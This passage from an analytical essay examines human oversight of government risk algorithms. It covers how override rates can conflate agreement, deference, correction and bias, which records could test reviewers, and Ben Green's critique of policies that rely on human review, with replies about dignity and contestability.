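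Outsiders have had trouble finding out more. Eticas (2024) says that it offered to do an internal audit of VioGén but that the audit never happened. In 2021 it began an external audit instead, with a foundation that works with survivors.

### Agreement, deference, correction and bias

An override rate combines three things. Let *q* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear, and *m* the share of correct flags that they clear by mistake. Then

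override rate = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *m*.

Good reviewers have a high *c* and a low *m*, but the rate alone is not enough to work out either one. The four invented offices below each receive 1,000 flags.

| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | Override rate | Wrong flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 400 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 360 |
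| C | 400 | 360 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 380 | 40% | 30 |

Offices A and B have the same low override rate, but A's reviewers mostly agree with a good algorithm, while B's defer to a bad one. Offices C and D have the same high rate, but C's reviewers correct nine tenths of the algorithm's errors, while D's do no better than chance. D's override rate could also hide a bias. If half of its 1,000 flags concern foreigners, and 350 of the 400 people its reviewers clear are natives, they are clearing 70% of flagged natives and 10% of flagged foreigners.

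The Polish and Spanish rates could therefore come from offices like A or like B. In Poland, the evidence for B comes from staff reports, not from the rate. A regulator who treats a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping would also object to A, even though A has the fewest wrong flags left. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance comes close to this by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could respond by telling reviewers to reject more flags, which would raise the rate without improving their judgment.

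Override records are much more informative when they show the direction of overrides and what happened afterwards, as in US federal probation. Probation officers there use a risk tool to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction, and can override its category. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that officers overwhelmingly used overrides to move people into higher categories, and that the revised categories predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

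Such overrides make supervision harsher without making the predictions more accurate, a problem that the override rate alone cannot reveal. However, if closer supervision prevents some crimes, a person whom an officer rightly moved up may not reoffend, and the override will look like a mistake. Closer supervision can also make a wrong override look correct, because officers notice more of what the person does and may record more offenses.

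### Records that could test a review

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are agreeing, deferring, correcting or discriminating needs to collect more than a count of overrides.

| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Decisions on a random set of cases with the recommendation hidden | Agreement and deference |
| The reviewer in each case, with cases assigned at random | Inconsistent reviewers and different caseloads |
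| The direction of each override | Added leniency and added harshness |
| The person's group and score | Biased review and unequal flags |
| Later outcomes, including for people whom reviewers cleared | Corrections and new errors |
| A random sample of unflagged cases | Few rule-breakers and few checks |

The first record is the most direct evidence on the legal question of how strongly officials draw on a score. Suppose that officials who see the recommendation agree with it 95% of the time. If officials who cannot see it reach the same answer in 93% of similar cases, the recommendation changes few decisions. If they reach the same answer in only 60%, the recommendation has changed at least 35% of decisions, and the agency will struggle to argue that it is only advice. The Wisconsin trial made this kind of comparison for bail judges.

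Hiding recommendations from reviewers shows how much the recommendations influence them, but following a good recommendation is sensible, so the agency also needs to know whether the reviewers' decisions were correct. It usually has no outcome data on people whom reviewers clear, because nobody investigates them further. Suppose reviewers clear 500 flagged claimants, and the agency fully checks a random 100 of them. If ten of those broke the rules, then about 50 of the 500 did, and about 450 of the overrides were correct. The people doing the checks should not know what the reviewer decided, or they may repeat the reviewer's opinion.

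A random sample of unflagged cases, like the one DWP takes, shows how many rule-breakers the algorithm misses in each group. The sample also helps the agency count the innocent people in each group, which it needs to calculate a false positive rate.

Not every agency can run random checks. Courts cannot release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do, though they can compare judges who get similar cases by chance. Overrides may also be too rare to analyse. At a rate of 1%, an office with 5,000 cases has 50 overrides. If it has ten reviewers and compares two groups, that is about one override for each combination of reviewer, group and direction. A small office would learn more by giving all its reviewers the same test files, some with a wrong recommendation. It should also log changes to the data that reviewers enter, or it will miss workarounds like those in Poland.

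### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Those seven generally call for reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information, but none defines precisely what would count as meaningful.

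Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. People are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and explanations can make them trust wrong ones more. Second, the promise of human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should not use. If an agency expects officials to override an algorithm often because it is inaccurate, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

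One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. He argues that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

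Review can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective was among those disciplined. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green would make the agency justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. The agency would first publish a report showing that an algorithm suits the decision, that the chosen algorithm is reliable, and that tests support the planned form of human review. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the algorithm's use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

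Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since the agency chooses the tool, the threshold and the reviewers' workload. But the evidence on reviewers has become more mixed since Green wrote. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams that had a score seem to have protected children better, even though they did not simply follow it. Green wants laboratory tests before an agency adopts a tool, but such tests could not have measured injuries to children, so his scheme would need to allow randomised trials in real offices.

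His argument about fixing the algorithm is also weaker where the missing facts are too varied to build into a model. A model could include whether an investigator visited a family last month, but it is hard to list in advance everything a caller might say. Public approval also does not guarantee fairness to an unpopular minority. The Dutch parliament's inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal blamed parliament as well as the tax authority.

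### What review offers besides accuracy

Another reply to Green is that human review can matter for dignity as well as for accuracy, because an official can listen to people and answer them instead of treating them only as members of a statistical category. Green acknowledges this concern. He cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm.

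One office can treat claimants better than another even if both have the same error rate. For example, an official at the first office might tell claimants what looks wrong, consider their reply and explain the decision, while the second office sends a refusal with no reason.

That does not make the second office fair between groups. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) studies how the choice of decision-makers affects whether people subject to a decision find it fair. These perceptions matter, but someone can be satisfied with a biased decision because the official was polite, particularly if they never learn how others were treated.

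Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, has more tangible benefits. Mohammed, the student DUO fined, got his fine struck down because he could challenge it in court. One such success barely changes an average, but it mattered a great deal to him. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the decision burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot afford to use it. That is a good reason to offer a hearing without waiting for a complaint. The hearing can follow a decision such as a property valuation, but it should come before the agency acts if the harm would be hard to undo, as with a night in a cell.

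A named official can also take responsibility for a decision, which software cannot. Green is right that this can turn into scapegoating, but it doesn't have to if each person answers for what they control. The official can answer for reading the file and giving honest reasons, and the agency's leaders can answer for the software and the caseload. A Polish caseworker who had no time to consider a profile, and good reason to fear changing it, could not fairly take the blame for it. The unemployed person also had little chance to be heard, since the law gave them no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention.
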